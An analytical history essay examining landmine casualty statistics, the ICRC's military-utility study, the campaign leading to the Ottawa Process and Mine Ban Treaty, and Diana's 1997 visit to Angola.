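The surveys give much higher death rates because relatives could report people who never got to a doctor. Andersson and colleagues' figures for Mozambique support the *Lancet* result. An average explosion there killed 1.45 people and wounded 1.27, so 53 percent of the casualties died, compared with about 28 percent in Bosnia. Ascherio's team attributed 81 percent of the injuries it recorded to anti-personnel mines, so anti-tank mines, which can kill everyone in a vehicle, may account for part of the difference.

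The Mozambican data also show that the ICRC's proxy for civilians could badly undercount them. In Manica and Metuchira, women and children made up at most 23 percent of the victims, but 68 percent of the victims were civilians. A separate 1992 Cambodian study cited by Coupland found that only 27 percent of the injured men and boys had been engaged in military activity. Whether most victims were civilians depended mainly on whether the war was over. In Bosnia, where the war was still going on, more than half of the incidents that Andersson and colleagues recorded arose from military activity, mostly patrols.

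Neither survey supports strong conclusions about a whole country. The Afghan sites were only in provinces that the interviewers could easily reach, and Andersson and colleagues warned against treating their data as a complete national picture. Some hospital staff and aid workers refused to take part because casualty information had military value. In eastern Bosnia, one team spent three days in prison while the community it was surveying was being "ethnically cleansed".

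Retrospective surveys also undercounted older casualties. In the Afghan, Cambodian and Mozambican samples, Andersson and colleagues counted 195 casualties from 1980 to 1983 and 610 from 1990 to 1993, and concluded that the incidence had more than doubled. Some of that rise is probably real, but people forget older injuries or get their dates wrong, and families that died or scattered in the early 1980s could not be interviewed in 1994.

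The article also contains figures that can't all be right. Andersson and colleagues attribute 22 percent of the victims, 455 people, to households that had tried to remove mines themselves. Their counts by country add up to only 444 such households, so on average each would have had about one victim. Yet they calculated an excess risk of 19 percentage points for these households, which implies that only about one in four had a victim. The 22 percent is therefore implausible, but the finding that removing mines went with greater danger is plausible, since these households' odds of having a victim were about four times as high as those of other households.

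### Mines as a public-health problem

Public-health workers ask how many people in a population get hurt, who they are, what they were doing, and which of these things could be changed. In 1997 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention applied this approach to mines. Its report *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996* recommended the methods that had reduced deaths from car crashes, such as finding the groups at highest risk through hospital records and surveys, testing ways to protect them, and copying those that worked.

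The surveys found that walking to the fields and between villages was among the riskiest activities in Mozambique, Cambodia and Afghanistan, as was herding for Afghan nomads. People in all four surveyed countries sold mines as scrap metal, a practice that warnings about the danger could discourage. In Afghanistan, most discussion groups thought such warnings should go out by radio, especially on the BBC, or at community meetings.

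Rates also show changes over time. In Eritrea the incidence of mine injuries fell from 136.7 per 100,000 people in mid-1991, just after the war of independence ended, to 8.0 in late 1992. Deminers could not have cleared most of the country's mines by then. The rate probably fell because people who had been moving across unfamiliar ground learned which places to avoid. On the Afghan border, by contrast, the number of mine patients at the ICRC's hospitals in Pakistan doubled in 1992 from 50 to 100 a month, and the share who were children rose from 14 to 25 percent.

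The Eritrean victims also differed from the ICRC's usual patients, more than two thirds of whom were males aged 15 to 50. Children made up a larger share of victims in Eritrea than in other studies, perhaps because Eritrean boys start herding young. Three quarters of the returning refugees who set off mines at Hargeisa, in northern Somalia, in 1991 were children, according to a source that Coupland quotes.

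The most original part of the surveys was their data on the cost to families. More than half of all victims in the four countries went to hospital, where they stayed two months on average. In Cambodia, 61 percent of victims went into debt to pay for treatment, as did 84 percent of those among Afghan residents and refugees. The expense continued after discharge. Coupland put the price of an artificial leg at 100 to 150 dollars, and a young, active person might need a new one every two years.

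Andersson and colleagues also reported that households with a victim were "40% more likely" to have trouble providing food. This overstates their result, an odds ratio of 1.4. Odds are the number of households with the problem divided by the number without it. When a problem is common, as hunger was everywhere in the sample except Bosnia, an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in probability. If 60 percent of other households had trouble finding food, for instance, an odds ratio of 1.4 would mean that 68 percent of victims' households did, making them 13 percent more likely to have trouble.

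Mines also kept farmers off their land. Without them, the Cambodian households in the sample could have farmed 135 percent more land, while in Bosnia the figure was 11 percent and in Mozambique 3.6 percent. These figures are for land, although the article's summary describes them as increases in agricultural production. Production might rise by less, because a family that has lost its oxen or adult sons may not be able to farm the fields it gets back. The estimates also rest on what the communities reported, and Andersson and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overestimated the damage.

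Other doctors extended the argument to diseases. In *The Consequence of Land Mines on Public Health* (1996), written mostly by World Health Organization staff, Kakar, Bassani and colleagues argued that people whose path to clean water crosses a minefield drink from rivers instead and get diarrhoea. They also wrote that vaccination teams stay away from mined villages, and they discussed infections from untested blood. These mechanisms are credible, but Kakar and colleagues described them as probable and did not measure them. They conceded that it is hard to separate the malnutrition that mines cause from the effects of bombed dams and irrigation canals.

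Several of these doctors called mine injuries an epidemic. The word was useful to the campaign because doctors respond to epidemics with prevention as well as treatment, and Coupland listed a total ban among the preventive measures, along with clearance and teaching people to avoid mines. It was less accurate as a description, since mine injuries don't spread from person to person and, in Eritrea at least, had fallen by 94 percent without a ban.

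### From hospital cases to a total

Anyone estimating a national or worldwide total usually had to start with hospital records and divide the number of cases by the share of victims who reached a hospital. Nobody knew that share. The table shows the totals that 1,000 hospital cases imply under different assumptions about it.

| Share of victims who reach hospital | Total victims |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
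| 25% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 |

The estimated total grows faster as the share of victims recorded shrinks. With 1,000 recorded victims, an analyst who assumes a share of 10 percent overestimates the total by about 3,300 if the true share is 15 percent, but underestimates it by 10,000 if the true share is 5 percent. The plausible range of shares was wide. Coupland and Russbach thought that fewer than 10 percent of Afghan mine victims reached the ICRC's hospitals, while Andersson and colleagues found that more than half had gone to a hospital of some kind. Both could be right, because the ICRC ran only a few of the hospitals. But an analyst who applied one organisation's share to another's records could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

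Some estimates instead started with the number of amputees and added a guess for the number of deaths. Northern Illinois University's *Landmines in Cambodia* gives 40,000 amputees and assumes that at least as many people died in remote areas. That minimum of 40,000 deaths is almost three times the 14,000 in the count that Rutherford cites.

Household surveys avoid this division, but their results are hard to scale up. Andersson and colleagues counted 610 casualties outside Bosnia for 1990 to 1993, or about one a year for every 1,000 people in those samples. Afghanistan, Cambodia and Mozambique together had roughly 40 million people, so the same rate there would mean more than 40,000 casualties a year, while the ICRC estimated 24,000 for the whole world. Either the interviewers had visited places with more mines than average or the ICRC's figure was much too low, and the survey data aren't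 enough to tell which.

Most research on mine injuries still relies on hospital records. *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review* (2026) covers twelve studies of mines and unexploded munitions, with 13,270 injured people. Most of the data come from hospitals or registers.

### Where the global figures came from

The campaign's main casualty figure was about 24,000 to 26,000 people killed or injured each year, and the lower number came from the ICRC. Giannou explained in 1997 that the ICRC had combined statistics from hospitals and limb-fitting workshops in several countries with internal reports, and had extrapolated from published surveys. The ICRC considered the result conservative. Giannou did not give the calculation, so nobody outside the ICRC could repeat it.

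The same estimate circulated in several versions. CDC wrote of 800 deaths and 1,200 injuries a month, or 24,000 casualties a year. The figure of 800 deaths had already appeared in the ICRC's summary of the 1993 Montreux symposium. Kakar and colleagues gave nearly 10,000 deaths and at least 20,000 injuries. Rutherford reports that campaign groups used a figure of more than 26,000. *Seeds of death*, an article in the Australian left-wing newspaper *Green Left*, attributes to the ICRC a range of 12,000 to 24,000 for early 1995. If that is correct, the number that most people repeated, 24,000, was originally an upper limit.

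The wording of casualty claims changed as well as the numbers. Rutherford's article states at one point that mines kill more than 24,000 people a year, although the ICRC's figure included the injured.

The estimate of 24,000 casualties a year can be roughly checked against the ICRC's register of mine incidents, which recorded 9,384 casualties from more than 40 countries between January 1995 and November 1996. At 24,000 a year, there would have been about 46,000 casualties in that period, so the register would have included about one in five. Coupland was certain that it included only a small minority of victims. That fits an estimate of 24,000 or somewhat more, but it is weak support because Coupland worked for the organisation that produced the estimate. Only 17 percent of the casualties in the register were deaths, compared with a third or more in the surveys, which suggests that the register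 missed many people who died.

The figure of 110 million mines came from the US State Department, which estimated in 1994 that there were between 80 and 110 million mines in 64 countries. Patrick Blagden, a United Nations clearance expert, had told the Montreux symposium that there might be more than 200 million. The top of the State Department's range was then repeated as fact, and Andersson and Kakar both gave 110 million without the lower end. CDC gave a higher total of 120 million mines in 71 countries, drawing partly on a 1996 ICRC overview.

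Other well-known numbers restated existing estimates. The World Health Organization's claim that clearing the world's mines would take 1,100 years is the estimated total of 110 million mines divided by the 100,000 that clearance teams reportedly removed in 1993. People were also said to be laying two million new mines a year. As late as September 1999, CNN reported that armies and rebels were laying more than 40,000 a week, which is also about two million a year. Rutherford writes that the weekly rate had no factual basis and that the ICBL had already stopped using it.

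### The corrections

The estimates for particular countries were the easiest to test.

| Place | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 35 million, then 10 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Kuwait | 9 million | About 1.7 million |
| World | 80 to 110 million | 59 to 69 million |

Rutherford takes the argument about Afghanistan from Mike Croll, a historian of mines who opposed the ban. To lay 10 million mines, Soviet forces would have had to place about 3,000 a day throughout their nine-year occupation, which Croll considered unrealistic given the mountains and the style of fighting. The objection is reasonable, but it does not prove the figure false, because some artillery and aircraft can scatter thousands of mines in minutes and the Soviet forces were not the only ones laying mines there. The later State Department estimate of 5 to 7 million would still require 1,500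 to 2,100 a day over the same period.

People had estimated that Iraqi forces laid 9 million mines in Kuwait before and during the Gulf War of 1991, but a survey a few years later put the number at about 1.7 million. The estimate was more than five times the surveyed number, even though Kuwait is small and its minefields were only a few years old. There was little reason to expect better estimates for Angola or Cambodia, where several forces had been laying mines for decades.

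Some of the corrections were careless too. A Red Cross deminer said that the estimate for Angola would have required four jumbo jets full of mines every day for 20 years. A common estimate for Angola at the time was ten million mines, which over 20 years is about 1,400 a day, or roughly 340 per jet. A jumbo jet can carry many thousands of small mines, so the comparison is not evidence that the estimate was too high, though it may well have been.

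The most direct criticism came from the ICRC's own campaign, in an article by Giannou that the *BMJ* published on 29 November 1997, a few days before governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its list of fictions also includes the statement that over 100 million mines lie buried in more than 70 countries. Giannou wrote that nobody knew how many there were and that it mattered little, because a square kilometre of farmland in Angola is useless to its owners whether it contains ten mines or ten million. Kakar and colleagues had made the same point about a single field a year earlier, in a paper that opens with the figure of 110 million mines.

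Giannou thought that planners should ask how many people the mines were hurting, whether roads and farms were out of use, and what the local hospitals could manage. The ICRC had proposed a common reporting form for this purpose in Tokyo in March 1997. Estimates of the number of mines could also mislead planners. Blagden calculated that just stabilising the situation would take a fifty-fold increase in clearance capacity, with 170,000 to 200,000 new deminers and perhaps 2,000 deaths and injuries among them each year. A government that believed this, or the 1,100-year estimate, might reasonably have decided that clearance was hopeless.

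### Whether better figures would have sufficed

Rutherford argues that nobody seriously questioned the statistics until the months before the treaty was signed, when it was too late to distract attention from the issue. He is credible on this point because he was close to the campaign. CDC lists a K. Rutherford of the Landmines Survivors Network among the contributors to its 1997 report. He nevertheless writes that many of the campaigners' numbers were inflated and that journalists and officials repeated them without checking.

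Most of the published criticism that Rutherford cites dates from 1998, after the signing, and the inflated totals were still in use when Diana went to Angola in January 1997. Earlier doubts might not have changed the result, because the corrections lowered the estimated number of mines much more than the number of casualties. No survey showed that 24,000 casualties a year was an exaggeration, and the two studies of September 1995 suggested that the true figure might be higher.

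Rutherford himself gives more weight to the stories of individual victims, which he calls perhaps the most significant reason the movement gained attention so quickly. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in March 1995, six months before either household survey appeared in print, so a government could act without good survey data. The data were also not enough to produce an immediate ban, since the *BMJ* and *Lancet* articles came out nine days before governments met in Vienna to review the 1980 protocol, and that review ended without one.

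The best argument for the enormous numbers is that only they could have made busy officials and editors look at the subject. Soviet forces in Afghanistan and the factions in Cambodia used mines heavily in the 1980s without much international reaction. Croll believed that the campaign's images drew attention to an exaggerated problem and that public opinion followed. Nobody can test the argument, since no government received the corrected figures first. Accurate numbers would probably have justified the same policy, but they might have taken longer to attract notice.

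They would have made little difference to the ban's main opponents. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency accepted that mines remained after wars and caused many civilian casualties, but he argued that shells and bombs could not tell a child from a soldier either.

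## Harm weighed against military value, 1993 to 1996

Sherman's reply addressed only one of the campaign's legal arguments, that mines are unlawful because they strike soldiers and civilians alike. Rutherford considers a different argument, proportionality, central to the campaign. It depends on how the civilian harm mines cause compares with the military gain, and Sherman had already conceded much of the harm.

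Campaigners argued that an officer laying a mine cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because nobody can foresee who will step on it years later. They also argued that armies in general gained less from mines than civilians lost. Only the second argument needs statistics. It also applies the proportionality rule to a whole class of weapon, although the rule covers single attacks.

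Harm and military value also have no common unit, so nobody can say how many amputations would be justified by delaying an enemy battalion. Campaigners could avoid this problem if the military value turned out to be very small. Even a cautious casualty estimate would then outweigh it, and it would hardly matter whether mines injured 12,000 people a year or 26,000. Surgeons and survey teams were documenting the harm, but in 1993 governments had almost no evidence of how useful anti-personnel mines were to the armies that laid them.

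### Two panels of officers

In January 1994 the ICRC consulted national military experts in Geneva. Coupland and Russbach report that the experts generally agreed mines were necessary because any other system would need more resources and put more of their own soldiers at risk. They acknowledged the enormous harm to civilians but blamed irregular forces in civil wars, and maintained that their own armies used mines responsibly. The ICRC still decided the next month to support a total ban.

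The ICRC published its answer to the officers, *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?*, in March 1996. Patrick Blagden, the mine clearance expert who had spoken at Montreux, wrote most of it. He had been a British Army engineer for 34 years. In *Anti-personnel Landmines* (2004), he called his move from teaching how useful mines are to advising against them "quite a conversion".

The military historian Geoffrey Best spent November and December 1995 searching major military libraries for accounts of how armies had used mines. Blagden added notes from his visits to mined countries, and the ICRC consulted military officials from a dozen states. They used no classified material. For 26 conflicts since 1940, they tried to establish whether armies had laid, marked and mapped their mines as law and doctrine required, and whether the mines had achieved a military purpose.

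| Conflict | Purpose of the mines | Result, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1951–53 | Protect United Nations positions | Chinese infantry attacked through the minefields and took mines from them to reuse |
| India and Pakistan, 1965 | Defend the border plains | Both armies mapped the mines and soon cleared them; civilian casualties were negligible, and so was the effect on the war |
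| Vietnam | Viet Cong mines against US and Australian troops | Possibly many casualties, with no effect on the outcome except through public opinion at home |
| Rhodesia, from 1974 | Stop guerrillas crossing the border | Guerrillas with shovels crossed a 25-metre belt in about two hours, and later crossed belts up to 2 kilometres wide |
| Northern Namibia, 1988 | A planned 30-kilometre barrier | South African engineers abandoned the plan, partly because an enemy could drive round it in half an hour |
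| Kuwait, 1991 | Hold off the US-led coalition | A US division had expected to need 18 hours to break through and took 2 |

Blagden found few cases in which armies had followed the rules. The wars between India and Pakistan were the clearest exception. They were short, both armies were disciplined, and the minefields lay on farmland that both countries wanted back. He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Modern armies ploughed or blasted through minefields, and infantry willing to take losses walked across. An Indian general put the losses of well-trained troops crossing minefields at 1 to 3 percent.

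Minefields also hurt the side that laid them. In Korea, Australian troops suffered five casualties in an unmarked Canadian minefield, and some patrols were so afraid of the supposedly safe lanes that they stopped at the edge of their own mines. South African soldiers had accidents while replacing mines around their bases, because the mines had shifted in the soil by up to 30 centimetres.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, is the only case for which the study gives figures for both the failure of a minefield and its later victims. At independence in 1980, the country inherited more than 1.5 million anti-personnel mines along 766 kilometres of border. The mines had not kept the guerrillas out. They later killed more than 66 people, maimed an estimated 402 and killed some 9,000 cattle. According to the survey that produced these figures, they could be as much as 40 percent too low. Even so, the recorded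 human casualties amount to roughly one for every 3,200 mines, which supports Giannou's point that the number of mines is a poor guide to the harm.

Supporters of mines could reply that the Rhodesian army broke its own doctrine when, after a few months, it stopped guarding most of the belt with observation and gunfire. An unguarded minefield only slows an enemy down. Blagden answered that armies usually neglect their minefields because guarding hundreds of kilometres costs too much. If so, the harm mines do should be compared with their military value in practice.

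### How good the study was

The ICRC had a stake in the result. It had already called for a ban when it commissioned the study, and in 1995 it launched a kind of public campaign it had never run before, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*. Eight officers from eight countries met in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions in a personal capacity. One was Blagden, and four others had supplied the accounts of India, South Africa, Zimbabwe and the Philippines that the study relied on. The January 1994 panel had unanimously reached the opposite conclusion, so unanimity mostly reflected whom the ICRC had invited and whether they spoke for their governments.

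By August 1997 the ICRC had listed 55 endorsements of the study from 19 countries. Twelve came from Peru and none from the United States, Russia or China. In the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, ten officers who reviewed the study in 2004 reaffirmed it and even called mines unjustifiable under any circumstances. They met during a conference on the Mine Ban Treaty, which probably drew few sceptics.

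The study also contained mistakes. Blagden wrote that Australia, among others, had not kept full records of its minefields in Vietnam. Australia's defence minister objected in May 1996 that the Australian army had fenced, recorded and cleared them, and the ICRC printed his letter. The study used the inflated estimate of 9 million Iraqi mines in Kuwait, so the defences that failed were much thinner than Blagden believed.

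The most important weakness in Blagden's argument is the standard he applied, since few weapons as small as a mine decide wars. Chester (1999), in *Influence and Outcome*, a master's thesis by a US Army officer, points out that mines are tactical weapons meant to influence small battles, and that the difference between 500 and 1,000 of them matters a great deal to a commander on the ground. A minefield could save a platoon in an action that no historian described. Blagden complained that military historians had barely recorded what anti-personnel mines achieved, which partly explains why he found no decisive case.

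The officers' formal conclusions were more cautious than the campaign's use of them. They wrote that the available material "does not substantiate claims that AP mines are indispensable weapons", which leaves the armies to prove their case. That is reasonable given the casualties. The study showed that governments had defended mines for years without a public study of their performance, but it did not show that mines were useless.

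Better evidence came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which was working for the Pentagon and had no reason to favour a ban. In June 1994 it judged anti-personnel mines "of substantially more restricted utility than antitank mines". They would be too valuable to give up only if a defending army faced infantry that got close, left its vehicles and attacked on foot, separately from its tanks, and the institute thought it far from obvious that future wars would look like this. The ICRC chose which passages of this work to quote, but they are specific, and they describe the kind of attack that American planners did expect in one place, the Korean peninsula.

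Canada examined the military value of anti-personnel mines most directly only after it had given them up. In October 1999 its Department of National Defence (1999) published a study of how removing them would affect land operations.

### The generals' letter and the opponents' reply

The ICRC's list included no American officers, and the United States was the government campaigners most wanted to persuade. On 3 April 1996 the *New York Times* carried a full-page open letter to President Clinton from retired American commanders who supported a ban. Among them were Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition against Iraq in 1991, a past chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a general who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe. Rutherford counts 15 signatories and Chester 14. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation drafted and paid for the letter.

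The letter offered the signatories' judgement and no new data, so its value was political. Rutherford explains that the campaigners wanted to protect officials from the charge of endangering soldiers, and nobody could easily accuse Schwarzkopf of that. Otherwise the ICBL preferred not to discuss the military usefulness of mines, though it never denied that they were useful in certain situations. Canadian officials also avoided that debate because they feared it would send the issue back to the CCW or to the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, where any one state could block it.

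Opponents of a ban did not dispute the casualties. In 1995 the US Army claimed that anti-personnel mines had saved American lives in both world wars, Korea and the Gulf, though the claim did not include Vietnam. The United States officially held that soldiers could use mines discriminately in the right circumstances. Sherman did not think mines caused a unique humanitarian problem. Mike Croll called the mine "one of the most insidious weapons ever developed" but thought the movement to ban it was unlikely to do any good.

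The American government's best reply was that if the harm came from mines that stayed active after a war, mines that destroyed themselves within a set time would remove most of it and keep the military benefit. The ICRC's officers answered that such mines would still be dangerous while active, that nobody could mark them when aircraft or artillery scattered them, that armies would lay them repeatedly in a long war, and that some would fail to self-destruct. These objections are plausible, but they were forecasts, because the surgeons' records did not show which kind of mine had injured a patient, and the casualty surveys of 1994 and 1995 had measured the effects of ordinary mines.

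Clinton announced his policy on 16 May 1996, six weeks after the letter. The United States would pursue a global ban at some future date but keep self-destructing mines for use anywhere, and mines of every kind for the defence of South Korea. Chester concludes that little had changed, which he attributes partly to a united bureaucracy and partly to that year's election. Clinton, vulnerable over his own lack of military service, faced Senator Robert Dole, a visibly wounded veteran of the Second World War. In Chester's account, the ban's supporters lost despite an unusually strong coalition and a receptive president.

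### What lawmakers cited

The best-documented early decision is the American ban on exporting mines, which began after Senator Patrick Leahy and his wife met children disabled by mines on a visit to Central America in the early 1990s. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Human Rights Watch encouraged his proposal for a ban, and Congress banned exports in 1992. The Senate voted 100 to 0 the following year to extend the ban. Leahy held the first Senate hearing devoted to mines in May 1994, so Congress had passed the law before the hearing that assembled the evidence. Several American survivors testified, as did Rutherford, while the Defense Department declined to attend. However, a refugee organisation had already told senators in 1991 about victims in the Cambodian border camps.

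The basis of Belgium's decision is less clear. Its Senate passed the ban on 19 January 1995 and its lower house on 2 March. The ICRC lists Belgium with Austria, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland as countries where political pressure led to a review of the mines' military value, and which then decided that the harm to people far outweighed it. This account matches the ICRC's own conclusion so closely that it is weak evidence of what Belgian legislators had in mind. Any casualty evidence they considered must have come from hospitals, field reports or the global estimates, since neither household survey had yet been published. The Philippine armed forces had an additional reason, because they were fighting insurgents and thought mines would lose them the support of villagers and reduce their own mobility.

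By early 1996, 23 countries had banned all exports of anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC could name only those five as having renounced or suspended their own use. An export ban let a country's army keep its mines, so sympathy for the victims was enough to pass one. A government that gave up its own mines had to overrule or persuade its defence ministry, and pictures of injured children did not address the military argument for keeping them.

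South Africa banned mines in February 1997. That May, its defence minister, Joe Modise, told Rutherford in an interview that Schwarzkopf's support for a ban, as expressed in the letter, had greatly affected the decision. The letter was hardly the only cause, since South African campaigners also had close ties to the new government from the struggle against apartheid. But a general's opinion influenced Modise in a way that casualty figures might not have.

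Casualties could still put landmines on a government's agenda. In March 1996 Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, returned from Angola and wrote confidentially to Clinton and other senior officials, asking them to reconsider US landmine policy. Someone leaked the letter to the press, which revived the public debate, but Clinton's decision in May shows that the letter had limited influence.

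### From the failed review to the Ottawa Process

In the same months, governments were finishing the review of the CCW that France had proposed. Delegates met in Vienna from 25 September 1995, then twice in Geneva in 1996. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, explains that they considered only restrictions, not a ban. They discussed whether the rules should cover civil wars, how long unmarked mines could stay active, what to do about mines designed to defeat detectors, and how to limit transfers.

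Even on these points many delegations tried to protect the weapons they already had. The ICRC complained that they wanted the protocol to declare their own mines lawful, and wanted it rewritten if it did not. China reportedly resisted a requirement to put enough metal in mines for a detector to find them. The conference worked by consensus, so any government could hold up the result. Delegates did agree in Vienna to a separate protocol on laser weapons, which few armies had and none depended on. On 3 May 1996 they agreed to a stronger protocol on mines, which extended to civil wars but did not ban the weapons.

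Consensus also ended up helping the campaign. A government that wanted a ban could achieve nothing inside the conference, so it had little to lose by meeting others elsewhere. The ICBL had drawn up what it called a "good guy" list of states that supported a ban, and circulated it to journalists at the sessions. Newspapers could then ask other governments why they were not on it. The list also showed each government on it that others supported a ban, which matters to an official who has to justify breaking with larger allies.

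The campaign then asked the listed governments to meet as a group. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) describes a series of meetings in Geneva in the spring of 1996. Jody Williams coordinated the ICBL and so had reason to stress its role, but she acknowledges that the first meetings were tentative and that some campaigners feared governments would take over the process to weaken it. At the third meeting, on the day the review ended, Canada offered to host a conference in October where states that favoured a ban could plan how to get one. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland were among the countries that, like Canada, wanted negotiations outside the CCW.

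Canada was not an obvious leader at first. According to Rutherford, early meetings between its officials and Canadian campaigners produced little common ground. But the government elected in 1993 had promised to consult such groups on foreign policy. The campaigners' coalition, Mines Action Canada, built support through a telephone information line, letters to officials, survivors' testimony and the help of the singer Bruce Cockburn. The foreign ministry put coalition representatives on the Canadian delegations to the review in 1995 and 1996. By the time Canada made its offer, officials and campaigners had been working together for several months.

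At the October conference in Ottawa, governments signed a declaration of intent. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then challenged them to negotiate a simple treaty with no exceptions within a year. Williams recalls that even governments that truly wanted a ban were "horrified". They had expected only to draw up a plan. But they had just publicly declared that they wanted a ban, and refusing would have shown that they didn't mean it. The negotiation Axworthy started became known as the Ottawa Process.

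The casualty evidence did not change between May and October 1996, and no sudden disaster drew governments to Ottawa. Three months before Diana went to Angola, a group of states already had a commitment, a host and a date. The hospital data and the surveys had helped to persuade some of these governments that mines were a problem worth solving. The failure of the review, the campaigners' work in bringing the governments together, and a decision by one minister turned their separate positions into a negotiation. Rutherford gives the campaigners most of the credit. Axworthy told them at the conference that they were "largely responsible for our being here today", though this was also a polite thing for a host to say.

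### The SIrUS project

The Ottawa Process could ban one type of weapon, but the ICRC's doctors wanted a general test that governments could apply to any weapon, including those not yet built. Coupland's *The Effect of Weapons* (1996) proposed defining unnecessary suffering by the injuries a weapon causes, and the ICRC then assembled a group of experts to work out the details. They called the result the SIrUS Project, from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

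The reasoning had three steps. The group used the ICRC's wound database and military publications to establish what ordinary weapons such as rifles and shells do to the people they hit. It treated these effects as the yardstick for injuries that were not superfluous, as the ICRC's *Le projet SIrUS* (1998) explains. It then looked for effects that ordinary weapons do not normally have, and turned them into criteria. Coupland and Herby (2000), in *The SIrUS Project*, describe four. A weapon would be suspect if, by design and foreseeably, it had any of these effects:

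- a specific disease, an abnormal physical or psychological state, or a specific permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25 percent of its victims in the field, or more than 5 percent in hospital;
- the largest category of wound in the Red Cross classification;
- injuries for which there is no well-established treatment.

Buried mines meet the first criterion, because their design makes the loss of a foot or leg predictable. But Coupland and Peter Herby, a specialist on mines and arms in the ICRC's legal division, were concerned mainly with future weapons. They warned of beams and waves that could act on the nervous system and cause depression or convulsions. Protocol I already required its members to review the legality of new weapons, but the ICRC knew of only a limited number with any procedure for doing so. Four criteria with numbers attached would have given the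 other members a basis for starting these reviews.

Governments resisted mainly because the criteria left out military need. The old rule forbids suffering that is *unnecessary*, so a government may argue that a terrible injury is lawful if no other weapon would do the job. Under the doctors' criteria, medical effects alone would have been enough to identify a weapon as illegal, or at least to require its owner to defend it. This appealed to the ICRC, which had just spent years arguing with defence ministries about the value of mines. The ministries thought it meant that surgeons would judge the medical effects and nobody would consider military need.

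Hospital mortality was also a flawed measure because, as the ICRC's own mine patients had shown, it reflects transport and surgery as well as the weapon. An army with fast helicopters could push its opponent's weapon over the 5 percent limit by bringing in dying soldiers who would otherwise have been counted as deaths in the field. The criterion of permanent disability doesn't have this defect, but it would have raised awkward questions about weapons that governments had no intention of giving up.

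The ICRC eventually withdrew the proposal. Governments that review new weapons still decide for themselves how much suffering a military purpose can justify.

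## Diana in Angola, the British change of policy and the Mine Ban Treaty, 1997

The Ottawa Process was three months old when Diana, Princess of Wales, flew to Angola in January 1997. The governments taking part had until the end of the year to write a treaty, while Britain was trying to start talks on a ban in a different forum. Lou McGrath, who helped build up the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British mine-clearance charity, has since made three claims about Diana's influence, which the dates support to very different degrees. In an article MAG published for what would have been her 60th birthday, he says that she was largely responsible for influencing Canada, Norway, Belgium and other states to launch the process, that Britain declared a moratorium when she joined the campaign, and that the speed of the treaty "was down to her".

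### Three days in Angola

The British Red Cross organised the trip to support the Red Cross campaign for a ban. Diana had been one of its vice-presidents from 1993 until she resigned her posts in July 1996 (British Red Cross, 2021), so she travelled without an official position there. After two decades of civil war, estimates of the number of mines in Angola ranged from 9 to 15 million, and the ICRC had fitted 9,200 Angolan amputees with artificial limbs since 1979.

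Diana met patients in hospitals in Luanda, the capital, and in Huambo. At a limb-fitting workshop near Luanda, photographers took pictures of her with Sandra Tigica, a 13-year-old who had lost a leg to a mine. On 15 January she walked through a minefield at Huambo in front of the international press and set off a mine under supervision, as WGBH's *The day Princess Diana stepped into an active minefield* (2017) recounts. The HALO Trust, another British clearance charity, was working there, and its manager in Angola, Paul Heslop, led her in.

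The purpose of the walk was to get pictures. Heslop told The National that the night before, he had made HALO logos from a pillowcase and a blue felt-tip pen, and a maid had sewn them onto the body armour. In the photograph that newspapers still use, Diana appears to be alone beside a row of skull-and-crossbones signs, but Heslop was just outside the frame. The historian Angus Mitchell, in *Mine Games*, describes several "curated photo-ops" during the visit. The walk was still dangerous, because there were buried munitions on both sides of the path.

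In 2020 the National Archives in London released the British embassy's dispatches on the visit. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the ambassador, Roger Hart, thought the visit was a success. He told the Foreign Office that the Angolan authorities were "delighted", because it had drawn attention to their country at a critical point in the peace process, and that the British Red Cross and Diana were pleased too. The row in the British press had little effect locally, and the Angolan media ignored it. The Post presents the row as a stand-off between Diana and the Queen, but the passage it quotes from Hart concerns the Red Cross and the government. Hart was describing reactions in Luanda, and ambassadors seldom report that a royal visit went badly. His dispatches are good evidence that the organisers got the publicity they wanted, but they don't show whether any government changed its policy.

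Diana's visit to Angola could not have started the Ottawa Process, because Lloyd Axworthy had issued his challenge the previous October. McGrath's claim could be true only if Diana had privately influenced the governments of Canada, Norway and Belgium before the visit. MAG says it had been working with her for months before she went, but McGrath mentions no meeting or letter that reached any of the three. Diana said in June 1997 that she had been largely unaware of the problem until she went to Angola.

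### The "loose cannon" dispute

While Diana was in Angola, the *Times* and the *Daily Telegraph* reported that an unnamed minister had called her a "loose cannon" and her support for the Red Cross campaign "ill advised". According to the Irish Times' *Tory calls princess a loose cannon*, suspicion fell first on the armed forces minister, Nicholas Soames, who denied it, and then on Earl Howe, a junior defence minister. Howe admitted having lunch with two journalists but said he did not recognise the comments. A columnist in The Independent's *Where others fear to tread* named Howe as the speaker anyway and described Diana's walk through the minefield the next day as her reply. HALO must already have planned the walk, but the pictures were still an effective reply.

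The Conservative MP Peter Viggers, a member of the Commons defence committee, called Diana's remarks "very uninformed", and other Conservative MPs complained that she was siding with the Opposition, which wanted Britain to ban mines immediately. On the day of the walk the Labour MP Ann Clwyd submitted a parliamentary motion, *Landmines (No. 2)* (1997), congratulating Diana on exposing the consequences of the government's refusal to ban the production and use of mines completely. Seventy-two MPs signed it.

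Diana had called for a worldwide ban, which was already the government's stated aim. David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, had told Parliament on 22 April 1996 that Britain would work towards a total worldwide ban and destroy its stocks if other states agreed to one (Hansard, 1996). In the meantime it would destroy almost half its mines, stop exporting any, and use the rest only in exceptional circumstances and in marked, fenced or monitored areas. It would also go ahead with buying self-destructing mines to replace the old ones.

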